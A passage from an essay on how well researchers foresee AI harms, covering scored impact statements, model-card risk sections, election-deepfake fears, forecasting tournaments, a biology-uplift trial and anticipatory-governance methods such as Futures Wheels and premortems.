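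Several other harms are missing from both statements:

- Neither group discussed attacks in which the model itself writes and runs the code. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in this way against about 30 organisations.
- They did not mention writers and artists whose work developers would use without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries.
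- They did not discuss people losing their jobs. How many jobs AI has eliminated remains disputed, so this is a missing subject more than a proven miss.

Other people raised the subject of jobs less than five months after the GPT-3 paper. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records an October 2020 discussion of GPT-3 in which participants asked which jobs such models should automate. One of them doubted that companies should decide this alone.

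### Did one do better?

The two statements did about equally well if only the harms they named are counted. Brown and colleagues had seven hits out of eight and Ho and colleagues had three out of four, with one prediction in each statement undecided. Neither had a false alarm, which suggests cautious, general predictions more than great foresight. The scoring is also generous, because a prediction counts as a hit as long as the right kind of harm occurred.

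The GPT-3 statement still looks better overall. It warned about fraud and cheating, which have become two of the most common misuses of language models, whereas anyone relying on the diffusion statement would have prepared for the wrong misuse. Brown and colleagues also explained what was holding criminals back and what might change that.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," which introduced GPT-3, included an impact statement of 4,337 words, the longest at the conference, where the average was 169. Ashurst and colleagues note that some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis. The GPT-3 researchers also had the advantage of outside experts to consult and a finished system to test. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, had a technique for generating small images that nobody could yet control with written requests.

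A longer statement has more chances to predict a harm correctly, but length explains less of the difference between the two papers than it seems to. Ho and colleagues could have named sexualised images in two words, and Brown and colleagues wrote more than 4,000 without mentioning emotional dependence. The staff and the outside experts probably mattered more, because they supplied facts about what criminals were doing. Two papers can't settle the question, especially since people remember these two because their methods became so widely used.

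Neither group gave a date or a probability, which was typical. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined 300 of the NeurIPS statements and found that only 31 mentioned timing, usually only to distinguish immediate effects from long-term ones. Many authors named a broad area, such as healthcare, without explaining how their work would affect it. The next year's statements were similar. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found that authors repeated a small list of harms, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance.

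Brown and colleagues' prediction about essays would have been much more useful if it had said, for example, that within five years British universities would catch at least 1 student in 200 cheating with AI in a single year. That would have been narrowly correct, since the Guardian reported a figure of 5.1 in 1,000. In 2020 such a prediction could easily have been wrong, but a university could have used it to decide how soon to change its exams.

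## Predictions scored against recorded outcomes

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, checking thousands of published warnings against news reports of harm that AI systems had caused.

### Half a million model cards

Most of the warnings came from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Developers can attach a model card to each model they upload, describing its uses, limits and risks. In July 2024, 64,116 of the site's 461,181 cards (14%) had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Developers had left the template's request for information unanswered in 52,983 cases. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described any risks.

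Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the risks and sort them into seven categories. After they removed duplicates and near-duplicates, 2,863 risks remained. They compared the developers' warnings with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository contains 967 risks that researchers described in 43 academic and industry frameworks. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of AI systems that failed or did harm, and had 869 incidents by January 2025. For five of the seven categories, the table gives the category's share of each collection.

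| Kind of harm | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Social and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The two remaining categories are technical failures, and bias and toxic content. Together they made up about four-fifths of what developers wrote and half of the incidents. Developers can find such faults by running the model. This can show them that it fails on long texts, for example, but not who might use it for fraud.

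Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues found a warning in the catalogue that could cover this case, on the card of a text-to-video model. The warning, that the model "outputs realistic faces", is too vague to help anyone prevent a scam. They conclude that both developers and researchers tend to overlook harms that depend on how people behave.

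### What the shares can and can't show

The table compares how much attention each harm received, not whether people foresaw it. Suppose ten developers each list ten risks, and all ten lists include fraud. Fraud will make up only 10% of the listed risks, although every developer foresaw it. If 22% of later incidents involve fraud, the developers will seem to have overlooked it.

The cards were also not forecasts. Developers did not have to say when a harm would occur, and many of the incidents happened before July 2024, so a developer could have listed a harm after reading about it in the news. The incidents also did not necessarily involve the models on the cards. In one, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. Developers of language models, which make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, could not be expected to list that harm.

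For the comparison, Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of risk on the cards, including copies, because the other two collections also contain repeats. This gives extra weight to developers who copied a card and may not have thought about its contents. Including copies seems to have made little difference, since malicious use also makes up 4% of the distinct risks.

Errors in GPT-4o's sorting could matter more. Rao and colleagues tested it on the MIT repository, which people had sorted by hand, and it agreed with them 83% of the time. It put 32 risks, about 3% of the repository, under malicious use when people had put them elsewhere. The final comparison used the human labels for researchers' risks but GPT-4o's labels for incidents. If GPT-4o made the same mistake with incidents, that could explain much of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use. It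 can't explain the much larger gap for developers, because GPT-4o sorted their risks too.

The incident database has its own biases because it depends on what journalists report and volunteers submit. A journalist can report a deepfake scam the day after it happens, but a slow fall in translators' wages has no single date to report. The GPT-3 researchers were right to expect AI to use a lot of energy, but no single event would put that in the database. The database also counts each incident once, regardless of how many people it hurt.

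The table's row on social and environmental harms is therefore the hardest to interpret. Researchers may have raised false alarms, the harms may not have happened yet, or they may have happened without being reported in the news. Rao and colleagues reasonably think researchers were looking further ahead, but their data fit all three explanations.

The best-supported finding is that developers write little about risks. The share of model cards with a risk section fell from 17% in October 2022 to 14% in July 2024, while the number of cards grew fourteenfold. A card without a risk section gives no warning to people who download the model, though its developer may still have foreseen harms.

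### The elections of 2024

Incident databases, like histories of disasters, can't reveal false alarms. One of the best-documented false alarms in AI is the fear that AI-made fakes would decide the 2024 elections. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying the risk. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people voted, as Calvet-Bademunt recalls in an article for The Future of Free Speech.

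AI researchers were worried too. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite a large survey in which 86% of them were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 79% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that WIRED magazine had collected. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to talk to people at campaign events. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making a similar fake without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

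The most notorious American case was a robocall that reached up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters, in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Poynter (2024) reported that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message almost as easily. The consultant who ordered the recording faced a $6 million fine.

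WIRED's list probably missed some fakes, and counting fakes doesn't measure how many votes they changed. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, looked at election results in several places, including the UK and France, and according to Calvet-Bademunt found no significant evidence that AI had altered them.

Simon and Altay argue that existing research on elections already gave good reasons for doubt. Most voters have firm loyalties and see far more political messages than they can take in. One review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. AI makes a false message cheaper to produce, but the sender still has to reach and persuade voters.

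Kapoor and Narayanan had said much the same in 2023, when Meta released its language model LLaMA and journalists reported fears of a flood of misinformation. They deserve credit for a correct prediction, although they also checked it themselves. They relied on facts about voters and publicity. Without those facts, an AI researcher could know exactly how convincing the next generation of fakes would be and still be wrong about the election.

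Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, notes that the $187 million spent on the American elections that November was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle. About 90% of the ads came from groups linked to the Republicans, who did badly. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas.

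Losing candidates might have lost by more without the ads, so these results are only suggestive. Bode and Groome (2026), describing a meeting of researchers days before the vote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, write that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness remain open. But the midterms do weaken one defence of the 2024 alarm, which is that the warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted. Google and OpenAI did restrict what their chatbots would say about the 2024 election. Campaigns in 2026 were much less restrained, and there was still no sign that AI had decided the outcome.

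Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) suggested that the real harm may be deeper division and less trust. They may be right, but this prediction differs from the original one and is much harder to check. Most people who raised the alarm never said what result would prove them wrong, and the survey of AI researchers measured how concerned they were but not how likely they thought the harm was.

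### Forecasts with dates and probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided this problem. It asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

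The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. The experts had given it 8.6%, for a score of (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

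The Brier score also gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance, and says so, has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If they say 10% to seem more decisive, their expected score rises to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25, which is worse.

A single bad score is weak evidence that a forecaster is poor. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2.3% chance to each of 40 unrelated events and one of them happens, which is about what the forecaster should expect. The forecaster scores badly on that event, but the average Brier score across all 40 is an excellent 0.024. A forecaster who gave each event 8.6% would score better on the one that happened but worse on average, at 0.028.

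Language models also did better than most participants expected on three standard tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while the experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Including the olympiad question, the average probability was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. A single wrong belief about the pace of AI could have caused all four mistakes, so they were not independent.

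The participants overestimated progress in some technologies. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

### Simple rules and medians

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

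Such rules are less useful for a new kind of harm, which has no trend to continue. In 2016, three years before DeepNude, someone who extrapolated from the number of AI undressing apps would have predicted that there would never be any.

Median forecasts did better than individual ones by about one standard deviation, but they did not beat the trend rule either. Combining forecasts helps because people's mistakes partly cancel out. If the right answer is 10 and three people guess 4, 9 and 18, the median is off by only 1, while the individual errors average 5. Combining doesn't help when everyone is wrong in the same direction, as most participants were about AI. Still, researchers could, with little effort, ask five colleagues how likely a particular harm is and use the median.

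Participants who had predicted the next three years well were about as worried about catastrophes by 2100 as those who had predicted them badly, and all the correlations were close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore did not show whose views to trust on the largest risks, and the forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked for decades. Another set of questions will have answers in 2030.

### A forecast that came true early

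The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys a panel repeatedly over three years. *Wave 2* (2025) covers answers that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave in August and September 2025. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave this a 60% chance of happening by 2040.

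An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, followed in November 2026. The 60% forecast earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the score ignores how early the proof came. An expert who spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have put only about 5% before the end of November 2026. A university or company that planned around 2040 would have been badly unprepared, even though the forecast was on the right side of 50%.

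Another of the panel's questions shows how easily people can misread a forecast. Panelists were given descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030. The institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that these are different, since someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report.

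### From biology tests to the laboratory

Forecasts about biology deal more directly with harm. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about language models. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The question itself may have caused part of that increase. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in experiments that picturing a hypothetical in detail can make it seem more likely.

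AI models did become very good at this kind of test. *AI and biological risk* reports that OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% of the questions right and outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even though each virologist answered only questions in their own specialty. Beating individual experts is close to matching a top team, though not quite the same.

A separate trial examined whether AI helped people in a real laboratory. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several language models. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill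 Uplift*, compare the median predictions with the results:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate predictions. They may have forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner. Only 17 virologists took part, so their median prediction could easily have been somewhat different, but Parry and colleagues found that the order of the groups was fairly stable.

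The trial was also small. Roughly five novices succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial can't show that AI made people worse or rule out a modest benefit. It does show that the median forecast was wrong, because a 27% success rate with AI would have meant about 20 successful novices.

The tournament's participants had underestimated how well AI would do on tests, whereas these forecasters overestimated how much it would help novices. Both results can hold because a model may be able to explain how to fix a failed experiment, but a novice still has to ask the right question, understand the answer and carry it out by hand. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones might help more. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

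### Capability and harm

Almost all the predictions scored so far are about capability, meaning what an AI system can do. These predictions are easier to score fairly because a test has a date and a result that everyone can accept. Harm also depends on what people do with the system. Someone who wanted to cause an epidemic, for example, would still have to obtain the materials and avoid detection. Before the 2024 elections, people correctly expected cheap, realistic fakes but were wrong about how the fakes would affect the results.

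When forecasters learned the laboratory trial's results, their estimates of harm changed much less than their estimates of AI's usefulness. Their median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. They considered the trial relevant, since they said that a fivefold benefit from AI in a future trial would roughly double the risk, but they thought a novice's skill in the laboratory was only one factor in that risk.

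Nobody will be able to score these outbreak forecasts properly for a long time. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. If 2028 passes without an outbreak, both will have a Brier score of almost zero. Even ten years without an outbreak would barely help to decide between them, since the chance of that is 97% if the first expert is right (0.997¹⁰) and 86% if the second is (0.985¹⁰). The difference between the forecasts matters a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the second expert expects five times as many outbreaks.

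## Anticipatory governance and scenario methods

A government that can't tell which forecast of a rare disaster is right can still prepare for more than one outcome. David Guston and colleagues at Arizona State University built an approach called anticipatory governance around this idea. Their Center for Nanotechnology in Society received $6.2 million from the US National Science Foundation for its first five years, 2005 to 2010. They had little to base a forecast on, because the products then on sale showed few signs of the revolution that justified most of the investment in nanotechnology.

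Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes anticipating from predicting. He wants people to discuss several plausible futures instead of planning for the single one they expect. Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, recalls that four founders of anticipatory governance defined it in 2008 as the ability to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape the issues" that new technologies raise. Guston adds that society should be able to manage a technology "while such management is still possible", which is a direct answer to the Collingridge dilemma.

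### Preparing for more than one future

Suppose a city expects a new technology to cause one of three problems, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Each would cause $100 million of damage, and the city can afford only one precaution. A precaution that prevents the most likely problem but does nothing about the other two leaves an expected loss of $50 million. A general precaution that prevents 60% of the damage from any of the three leaves an expected loss of $40 million. The specialised precaution is better only if the most likely problem has more than a 60% chance of occurring. Preparing for several futures therefore makes most sense when forecasts are weak, although it still requires identifying the right problems in advance.

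Guston's centre combined three activities. For foresight, its researchers wrote short scenes of possible futures based on the scientific literature, and nanotechnology researchers checked them for technical errors before classes discussed them. For public engagement, it held a forum in 2008 where ordinary citizens in six places in the United States deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement. It also arranged for social scientists to work inside laboratories, which Guston calls integration. He argues that these activities depend on each other, because citizens need several futures to discuss, and social scientists in a laboratory need to know what citizens value.

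A later article, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), responds to critics who thought the public knew almost nothing about nanotechnology and so had little to contribute. Guston thinks a representative group of citizens can make discerning judgements if they have time to deliberate, though he accepts that the process demands a lot of them.

In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a closely related framework called responsible innovation. It has four dimensions:

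- Anticipation: researchers ask systematically what might happen as a result of their work.
- Reflexivity: they examine their own purposes and assumptions.
- Inclusion: people outside the field have a say.
- Responsiveness: researchers and funders change direction in light of what they learn.

Guston's foresight corresponds to anticipation and his public engagement to inclusion, while his work inside laboratories is mainly meant to encourage reflexivity. Responsiveness is probably the hardest of the four to achieve, because it requires people to change plans they have already made.

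Stilgoe and his co-authors illustrated the framework with SPICE, a British project on whether spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the planet. The team planned to test its equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon about a kilometre above the ground. In 2011 a review panel was satisfied the test was safe and legal, but wanted the team to do more to examine the wider implications and learn what the public thought. The funder postponed the test, and the project's leader called it off in 2012, partly because of concerns about a patent application by people connected with the project. The patent application makes it hard to tell how much the review mattered, but the funder did change its plans without anyone having to predict what stratospheric spraying would eventually lead to.

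### A Futures Wheel for a veterans' chatbot

The futurist Jerome Glenn devised the Futures Wheel in the early 1970s. It needs only a group of people and a large sheet of paper. They write a change in the middle and its direct consequences in a ring around it, then add two more rings, each listing the consequences of the items in the previous ring. They decide which consequences deserve action only after completing all three rings. The exercise is simple enough that researchers have used it to compare people with AI models.

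Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, imagine that the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers a chatbot to veterans waiting for a mental-health appointment. They don't use a Futures Wheel, but many of the risks they list would fit on one. The table turns some of those risks into chains and fills in the missing links for illustration.

| First round | Second round | Third round |
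|---|---|---|
| Veterans talk to the chatbot every day while they wait | Some come to depend on it and stop going to counselling | Officials point to heavy use of the chatbot to justify cutting in-person services |
| The app stores intimate conversations | Some of the records mention abortions | A state bans abortion and prosecutors ask for the records |
| Some veterans say they are suicidal | The app alerts the police | Veterans hear about the police visits and stop telling the chatbot the truth |
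| The chatbot responds badly to transgender veterans | They stop using it | Officials read the low usage as a sign that they need less help |

The chatbot's developers could find most of the first column by testing it. They would be much less likely to find the budget cut, because it depends on officials who have never seen the software and could happen even if the chatbot worked perfectly.

The chains also suggest where the department could act. It could promise not to count chatbot conversations as treatment when it sets the counselling budget. It could delete conversations after a few weeks, and let veterans choose in advance whom the app should contact in a crisis. The department could take all of these steps without knowing how likely the outcomes in the last column are. Deleting conversations would also protect veterans from hackers, whom the table does not mention.

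A full wheel quickly becomes too large to act on. If every entry leads to three more, a group will have 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 consequences after three rounds. The method has no rule for choosing among them, so people rely on their own judgment of what is likely and serious, which the previous evidence gives little reason to trust. A wheel also branches outwards, so people can easily miss feedback loops. If officials cut in-person services, for example, veterans will wait longer and use the chatbot more, and the increased use will then seem to justify further cuts.

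The result depends heavily on who takes part. Katzman and colleagues suggest that including transgender veterans and social scientists would reveal the chatbot's poor responses to some users. A group of engineers might fill all 39 places without mentioning those responses.

### Stories by people outside the field

Scenario writing explores fewer futures in more detail, as short stories. Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger used it to study generative AI in the news. In one survey, 119 news consumers, technology developers and content producers wrote stories about harm that generative AI might do. The researchers sorted the harms into themes, such as labour and media quality.

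They then joined Julia Barnett to ask what people would want done about such harms. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, ran the study as follows:

1. Each participant read three stories about different harms, such as unemployment or sensationalism, set in the United States five years ahead.
2. After each story, the participant named four people or organisations that could prevent the harm, and what each should do.
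3. The researchers merged similar proposals, which left 228 across ten harms.
4. A second group of participants rated how far they agreed with the proposals and how much priority each deserved.
5. A language model condensed the highest-rated proposals into one-page fact sheets for policymakers, and an expert on the team checked them.

This time GPT-4 wrote the stories. Barnett and colleagues explain that people's own stories tend to combine several harms, which makes it harder to ask about one at a time. That is a sensible reason for a survey, but separating the harms makes the stories somewhat less realistic. A publisher that replaces its fact-checkers with AI, for example, causes both unemployment and errors, and a reader who saw both might propose something different.

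The researchers started with the ten harms that rated highest on a combined score, mainly for severity. One researcher then replaced three of them with harms more open to regulation, for example replacing clickbait with a lack of fact-checking. The researchers also excluded proposals that no policymaker could carry out, such as families confronting relatives addicted to AI content. The remaining proposals therefore show what the participants wanted governments, companies and other institutions to do about harms that the researchers had mostly chosen.

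The first survey was also small. Participants made about 48 proposals per harm before merging, and each participant could make 12 in total, which implies only about 40 people. Their answers may partly reflect how vivid the stories were, as Tetlock's experiments suggest. For a policymaker, the proposals are still useful evidence of who people think should be responsible, though not evidence that the harms will occur.

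### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, a colleague of Guston's, developed a way to raise such questions while research is still under way. In his programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory for about 12 weeks and watches how people work. *Sociotechnical integration research* describes how the visitor shares these observations with them during the study instead of saving them for a later publication.

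The visitor also meets regularly with a researcher to discuss a decision the researcher is making. They go over what the choice is, why the researcher favours one option, what the alternatives are and who might be affected. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, which describes a later use of the method, divides the process into three stages. At first, assumptions about society influence the research without anyone noticing. The researcher then becomes aware of them, and may finally make a deliberate change.

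Fisher and Guston's progress report, *STIR* (2012), describes a plan for ten doctoral students to carry out 20 of these studies. People in many laboratories at first denied there was anything to discuss. One director told Shannon Conley, who was studying genetics laboratories, "We don't really make decisions around here." At the end of one exercise, a researcher in the same study exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!"

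Some laboratories also changed what they did:

- Several biologists started wearing lab coats again after a visitor questioned their safety practices.
- A researcher was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He had found none after the wet cycle, but in conversation with the visitor the idea of studying the dry cycle came up. He switched, and the new tests were much more revealing.
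- An environmental engineer called a discussion about disposing of nanomaterials "a waste of time". Soon afterwards he stopped putting them in the ordinary rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste, which the group could not settle.
- A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

Only the detergent and rubbish cases have much to do with downstream harm. In both, the researchers were handling the material that might do the harm, and could ask where it would go next. That question is much harder to answer for the inventors of a general method such as pix2pix.

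Outsiders who join a research project may foresee harms better when they can meet the people at risk. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* describes a medical project in which social scientists studied how neuroscientists dealt with patients who had experimental brain implants. They found that people had not thought enough about what should happen when a trial ended, including who would maintain or remove the implants. They concluded that such trials need exit plans.

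Fisher and Guston give good evidence that visitors can influence research, but not of how often they do. They ran the programme and chose which changes to describe. The laboratories had agreed to take part, so they may have been more open to change than most. Each student was to study two laboratories in different places, but both would have a visitor, so comparing them could not show what would have happened without one. The biologists might have gone back to wearing lab coats anyway, since one of them had already been thinking about it.

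A year and a half after a study in his laboratory, one director said that some of the changes had lasted and others had not. He thought they lasted only when they fitted a student's own reasons for doing the research. If he is right, the method will work best on people who already care about the problem. Critics worried instead that social scientists who work so closely with scientists become complicit in the scientists' overconfidence, a concern that *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* also addresses.

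### Ten years of scenarios in computing

Scenario methods have recently become much more common in computing. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers from January 2015 to January 2025. Of the 555 records they found, 59 were full studies that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. These studies averaged two a year from 2015 to 2020 and reached 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of them, all but one published in 2022 or later.

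Only ten of these studies were mainly meant to anticipate threats and risks, including the survey by Jantunen and colleagues about five fictional systems. The largest group, 22 studies, used scenarios to find out what people needed or valued. Twelve helped marginalised groups imagine the technology they wanted, another ten encouraged ethical reflection, and five explored reactions to new kinds of device or system.

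People without professional expertise in the technology helped to write or judge the scenarios in 64% of the studies, but they often had little influence. In 21 studies, participants only gave feedback, ranked options or answered set questions. In 17 they helped to create the scenarios, and in five they shared control of the project as equals. In one of those five, ovaHimba people in Namibia and Angola walked through their communities together and discussed how green energy might help them.

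The ten studies of threats and risks gave participants less power than some of the other studies did. By the review's classification, none gave participants an equal say, and in five, experts alone wrote the scenarios. It is strange to leave people out of studies like these, because those who might be harmed often know things about their own lives that the experts don't.

The review records who wrote and judged the scenarios, but gives no figures for how far ahead they were set or how many studies checked whether the exercise changed anything. One participant in a study of AI harms asked, "Why the heck didn't we think like this before?" But people can be enthusiastic about an exercise without changing their plans.

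The review also left out short papers, workshop reports, and work in law, policy and futures studies published elsewhere. Researchers in those fields may follow up their scenarios more often. Within computing, the review can show that scenarios are popular and how researchers use them, but not whether they help.

### Can a scenario be wrong?

The main objection to these methods is that nothing could prove them wrong. If a group writes four scenarios and one comes true, the exercise looks insightful, but if none does, the group can reply that it never made a prediction.

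Researchers at Guston's centre noticed part of this problem. Their methods depended on futures being plausible, but they realised that the concept of plausibility was underdeveloped and started a project to study it. Guston suggests that plausibility might complement probability or even replace it. Replacing it would be a mistake for anyone who has to allocate a budget, because one plausible future can be a hundred times more likely than another. Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, describes anticipatory governance as preparedness "based on knowledge of what may come in the future". People who say they aren't predicting the future still need some of that knowledge to decide which futures to discuss.

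Aykut et al. warn in an editorial in Science & Technology Studies that expert work on the future can narrow the range of possibilities people consider. For example, an official who has spent a day on four scenarios may feel prepared and stop looking for others.

Katzman and colleagues reply that accuracy is the wrong standard, because the purpose of anticipation is to change what happens, and a warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm. They would instead judge developers by how they looked for harms, what they did about them and what they recorded. If an AI product later hurt someone, policymakers could use those records to decide whether the harm had been reasonably foreseeable. Because the records would predate the harm, they would leave less room for hindsight bias. Katzman and colleagues admit that companies could produce the paperwork for show, but think it would still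 give auditors something to examine.

This answers the objection only partly. The developers of the veterans' chatbot could invite the right people, fill in every ring of the wheel, document it all, and still choose useless precautions. A stricter standard is whether the exercise led them to a better decision than they would have made otherwise, which can be tested, at least in principle. Scenarios can also fail in a way that anyone can check. A group that writes four scenarios implies that these are the futures most worth preparing for, so the exercise has failed if a serious harm arrives that resembles none of them.

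The laboratory changes, the postponed SPICE test and three scenario workshops that Guston reports on are reasonable evidence that these methods change some decisions. One workshop led researchers to change the focus of their work on a device that would scan blood, urine or saliva for early signs of disease. The other two, one with an energy research group and one about the centre's own future, provided what he calls important strategic guidance.

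Evidence that the new decisions were better is much harder to find. The detergent study comes closest to providing it, because the dry-cycle tests revealed something that the wet-cycle tests had missed. Guston does not say whether the diagnostic device became safer or more useful after the workshop. Many of the people assessing these methods also helped to create them. For example, *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering* (Radetz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the merits of the Arizona centre, and its co-authors included Guston and Fisher.

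Fisher's method would be fairly easy to test more rigorously because each visit lasts only 12 weeks. A funder could recruit 40 willing laboratories, choose 20 at random to receive a visitor first, and ask independent experts to compare the two groups' decisions without knowing which laboratories had been visited. If the experts found that 12 of the 20 visited laboratories had dealt with a serious risk, compared with 5 of the other 20, that would be far more persuasive than more accounts of individual successes.

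## Experiments on methods meant to improve foresight

Experiments have tested several methods that are quicker than Fisher's laboratory visits. Some of the experiments are decades old, most are small, and they measure different things.

### Imagining that it has already happened

In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington compared ways of asking people to explain an event. A manager could ask a team, "Why might our new colleague leave within a year?" or could say, "It is a year from now and our new colleague has left. Why?" The second version places the departure in the past and also treats it as certain, and the researchers varied these two features separately. People who took an event as certain gave longer explanations that included more specific events (a row with the boss, say, instead of low morale). Placing the event in the past made little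 difference by itself.

The psychologist Gary Klein developed an exercise called the premortem. A team about to start a project imagines that the project has failed completely, and each member writes down why. The members then read out their reasons in turn. Klein argues that this makes doubts easier to voice, because the team has been told to find flaws.

In a 2007 Harvard Business Review article, Klein wrote that the 1989 study had found a 30% improvement in people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes. Management guides often repeat the figure, but the experiments don't support this claim. They examined the number and type of reasons people gave but didn't test whether the reasons were correct, so the 30% could at most describe an increase in the number of reasons people gave.

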